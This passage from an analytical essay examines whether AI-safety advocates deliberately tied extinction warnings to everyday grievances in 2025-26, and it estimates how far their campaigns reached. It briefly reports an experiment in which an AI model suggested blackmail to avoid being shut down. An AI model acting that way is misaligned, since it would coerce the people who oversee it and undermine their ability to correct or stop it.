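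Still, the coalition looks more like several groups reaching the same demand than a campaign that extinction-focused advocates designed. The vote also came the day after YouGov finished its June survey, so the victory itself can't have affected the rise YouGov had found by then.

### Is this manipulation?

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, thinks some of this was deliberate. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, although he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. He cites as evidence a large British study of such messages, almost certainly Social Change Lab's.

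Ng worries that one-sided messages produce bad laws. He blames oil companies for spreading fear of nuclear power, which he says led countries to burn more fossil fuels and caused millions of early deaths from air pollution. He thinks people already overestimate data centres' environmental impact, and that businesses worsen fears about jobs by blaming AI for layoffs it didn't cause. The nuclear example is a good reminder that excessive caution can also kill people, but it can't show which fears about AI are excessive.

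Weiss-Blatt makes a broader accusation in Techdirt's *2023*, describing an influence campaign backed by technology billionaires. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, a review of a documentary about AI, Weiss-Blatt (2026) says there is "a well-oiled machine" behind AI panic. She points to a $500,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute to the Center for Humane Technology, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned about existential risk.

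That grant is good evidence that a funder paid for coordination. But the groups it was meant to unite already shared a fear of catastrophe, so the grant doesn't show that anyone attached that fear to complaints about jobs or electricity. Weiss-Blatt's more relevant evidence is the British trial. According to Reletter's listing of her newsletter, *AI Panic*, she sees the trial as a sign that "doomers" are changing their message after years of failing to interest the public in extinction.

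One reply is that the everyday harms are real. Ng himself says warfare, the environment, lost jobs and children's welfare deserve serious attention. A campaigner who learns from a survey that people care about children, and then gives them accurate information about chatbots and children, hasn't deceived anyone.

The reply fails if campaigners use a claim they don't believe. They have the clearest temptation to do so over water use. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that AI safety advocates and other opponents of AI often disagree about how much water data centres use. Weiss-Blatt thinks fears about water use are badly exaggerated, citing figures from one Arizona county where data centres used 905 million gallons in a year and golf courses used 29 billion. An advocate who agreed with her but campaigned on water shortages anyway would be doing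 what Ng describes, though Ng does not name a group that has done so.

The best-documented case of someone rewording a message to get more attention involves a catastrophic warning. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told an audience of creators about his video on an experiment in which an AI model suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views.

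Defenders can also point out that the strategy was public. Trippenbach and colleagues released their paper openly, and the think tank where one of them works summarised it in *AI risk communication for public mobilization*. Social Change Lab described its plans on a public funding site. But sharing a strategy with people who read research papers doesn't make it clear to people who see an advertisement. A mother who signs a petition about chatbots may have no idea that its organisers are mainly worried about extinction.

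How much that matters depends on what the petition asks for. Requiring companies to test chatbots for safety before release could protect her children, whatever the organisers' motives. But if the petition asks for a limit on the computing power used to train AI, she may have helped to pass a law that does little about the harm she cares about.

McCoy replies that the concerns belong together because they share a cause, unaccountable power. This explanation fits surveillance and layoffs that make a few companies richer, but it works less well for a teenager who uses free software to make a fake nude image of a classmate. It also doesn't fully cover extinction, because an AI system that nobody can control would be dangerous even if an elected government had built it. Stronger public oversight might make such a system less likely, but it wouldn't solve the technical problem of controlling it.

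### Would a broad movement forget about extinction?

Leicht has almost the opposite worry to Ng's. He fears that everyday grievances will take over the movement and that extinction will drop out.

Leicht argues that movements need simple demands that stay the same for years, whereas experts keep changing their minds about which AI policies would help. He says a demand to limit AI systems trained with about $10^{25}$ computing operations, for example, would already be unworkable. A year later, the Sanders–Casar bill proposed a pause above exactly that level. Leicht also notes that AI safety has no visible measure of success, since nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling.

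He expects that without clear demands or visible progress, the movement will drift towards more popular causes, such as the environment, inequality or hostility to technology companies. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with rules that do nothing about catastrophic risks.

He thinks a movement could also damage the genuine public support and expert credibility that AI safety already has. A few thousand activists matter to politicians mainly as a sign of what many other voters think. If politicians learn that a wealthy donor recruited and trained the activists, they will stop seeing them as that sign and may start to doubt other support for AI rules too. And if activists behave badly, opponents can blame every researcher who works on the same problem.

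Some signs of both problems have appeared since. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (May 2026) asked whether Kremer was the "witting or unwitting" conservative face of a movement that effective altruists had launched. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, because clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language.

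But a narrow focus on extinction can damage credibility as well. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from a co-founder of Stop AI, a group whose slogans included "AI Will Kill Us All", according to Weiss-Blatt. The man police arrested for the attack on Sam Altman's home had reportedly written about existential risk. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. These cases suggest that a group's discipline and the tone of its warnings matter at least as much as the number of issues it covers.

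McCoy calls Leicht's position a kind of "anti-politics". He told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI regardless, and that the organised groups that take part will decide what goes into the law. If AI safety advocates stay away, he argues, lawmakers will leave out their concerns. He also thinks that argument alone will never match the industry's money, so advocates need allies with power of their own. Transformer adds that extinction already ranked last among the public's concerns in Seismic's research, so it has little prominence to lose.

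This is a good answer to anyone who wants to avoid politics, but it doesn't show whether the allies will keep extinction on the agenda. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Sanders, one of the country's best-known economic populists, took up the issue by proposing to ban superintelligence. But his bill was still in committee that November, when voters approved dozens of local restrictions on data centres for reasons that had little to do with extinction.

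The forum post describes a more hopeful precedent from Britain. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died in 2017, her father campaigned against the harmful material that Instagram's algorithm had shown her. Attention moved from individual posts to the design of social media platforms, and the Online Safety Act eventually gave a regulator wide powers, which the government later extended to AI chatbots. One kind of everyday harm therefore led to broad rules. But those rules deal mainly with harm to individual users, and stopping an AI system from escaping human control would need quite different ones.

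Leicht accepts some public campaigning, but prefers separate organisations with narrow causes. He praises Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Trippenbach and colleagues agree with him that a movement focused only on AI safety would be a mistake, but disagree with him over whether advocates can start with everyday grievances and still steer the result towards catastrophic risks.

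### Could these campaigns have moved opinion in 2025?

The dates make it unlikely that deliberate bundling caused the rise in the first half of the year:

| Date | Campaign activity |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Two AI safety groups test ways of warning about extinction |
| June 2025 | Seismic surveys five countries |
| October 2025 | Seismic tests messages about six themes, and the Future of Life Institute publishes the Superintelligence Statement |
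| November 2025 | Trippenbach and colleagues publish their strategy |
| March 2026 | Social Change Lab runs its British trial, and two broad coalitions announce themselves |

People close to the movement saw little sign that advocates were using the strategy before anyone wrote it down. In June 2025, Social Change Lab wrote in Waging Nonviolence that resistance to AI was "disparate and localized" and that its early efforts had yet to connect. Five months later, Transformer still found little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, neighbours of data centres and researchers worried about superintelligence.

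The reach of the campaigns was also limited. ControlAI's own YouTube channel received only about 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026. Paying established creators worked much better. One collaboration in 2025 received 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million. If every view came from a different American adult, the two videos reached

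$$\frac{1.6 + 1.8}{266} \approx 1.3\%$$

of the country's roughly 266 million adults. Based on Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, extinction headlines might raise concern about extinction by about 6 points if every adult read them. Reaching 1.3% of adults would then raise it by less than 0.1 points. A good video is probably more persuasive than a few headlines, but even an effect ten times as large would add less than a point. Including Spartz's video with 10 million views raises the original estimate to only about 0.3 points.

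The Future of Life Institute began funding creators in 2025 and had supported 30 projects by the following spring. It planned to spend $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year, less than half a cent per American adult. Leading the Future, a network of political groups that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its offshoot Build American AI was preparing a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign that October, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). If advertising budgets had decided public opinion, Americans should have become more positive about AI.

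Counting views and advertisements misses indirect influence. Over about a decade, wealthy donors had given hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade governments, universities and other elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously. This may have affected what company leaders said in interviews and what journalists covered in 2025, and it is the best argument that organised advocacy contributed to public concern. But the money funded warnings to elites about catastrophe, not an effort to link those warnings to household grievances.

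Advocates may have mostly responded to public anger about AI rather than created it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a surge of populist anger at AI companies gave safety advocates a new opportunity. The dates fit this explanation better, since the broad coalitions formed after public opinion had worsened.

By mid-2026 the campaigns were large enough to have more influence. Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Most of that money probably came too late to affect YouGov's April 2026 poll, in which the share of respondents expecting AI to harm society was about the same as in June 2025.

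The effect of a local campaign would be easier to measure than that of a national one. Humans First concentrated on Florida, where it supported Governor Ron DeSantis's proposed AI Bill of Rights. If pollsters had asked the same questions in Florida and in similar states before and after that campaign, comparing how answers changed would give a much better estimate of its effect than national polls can.
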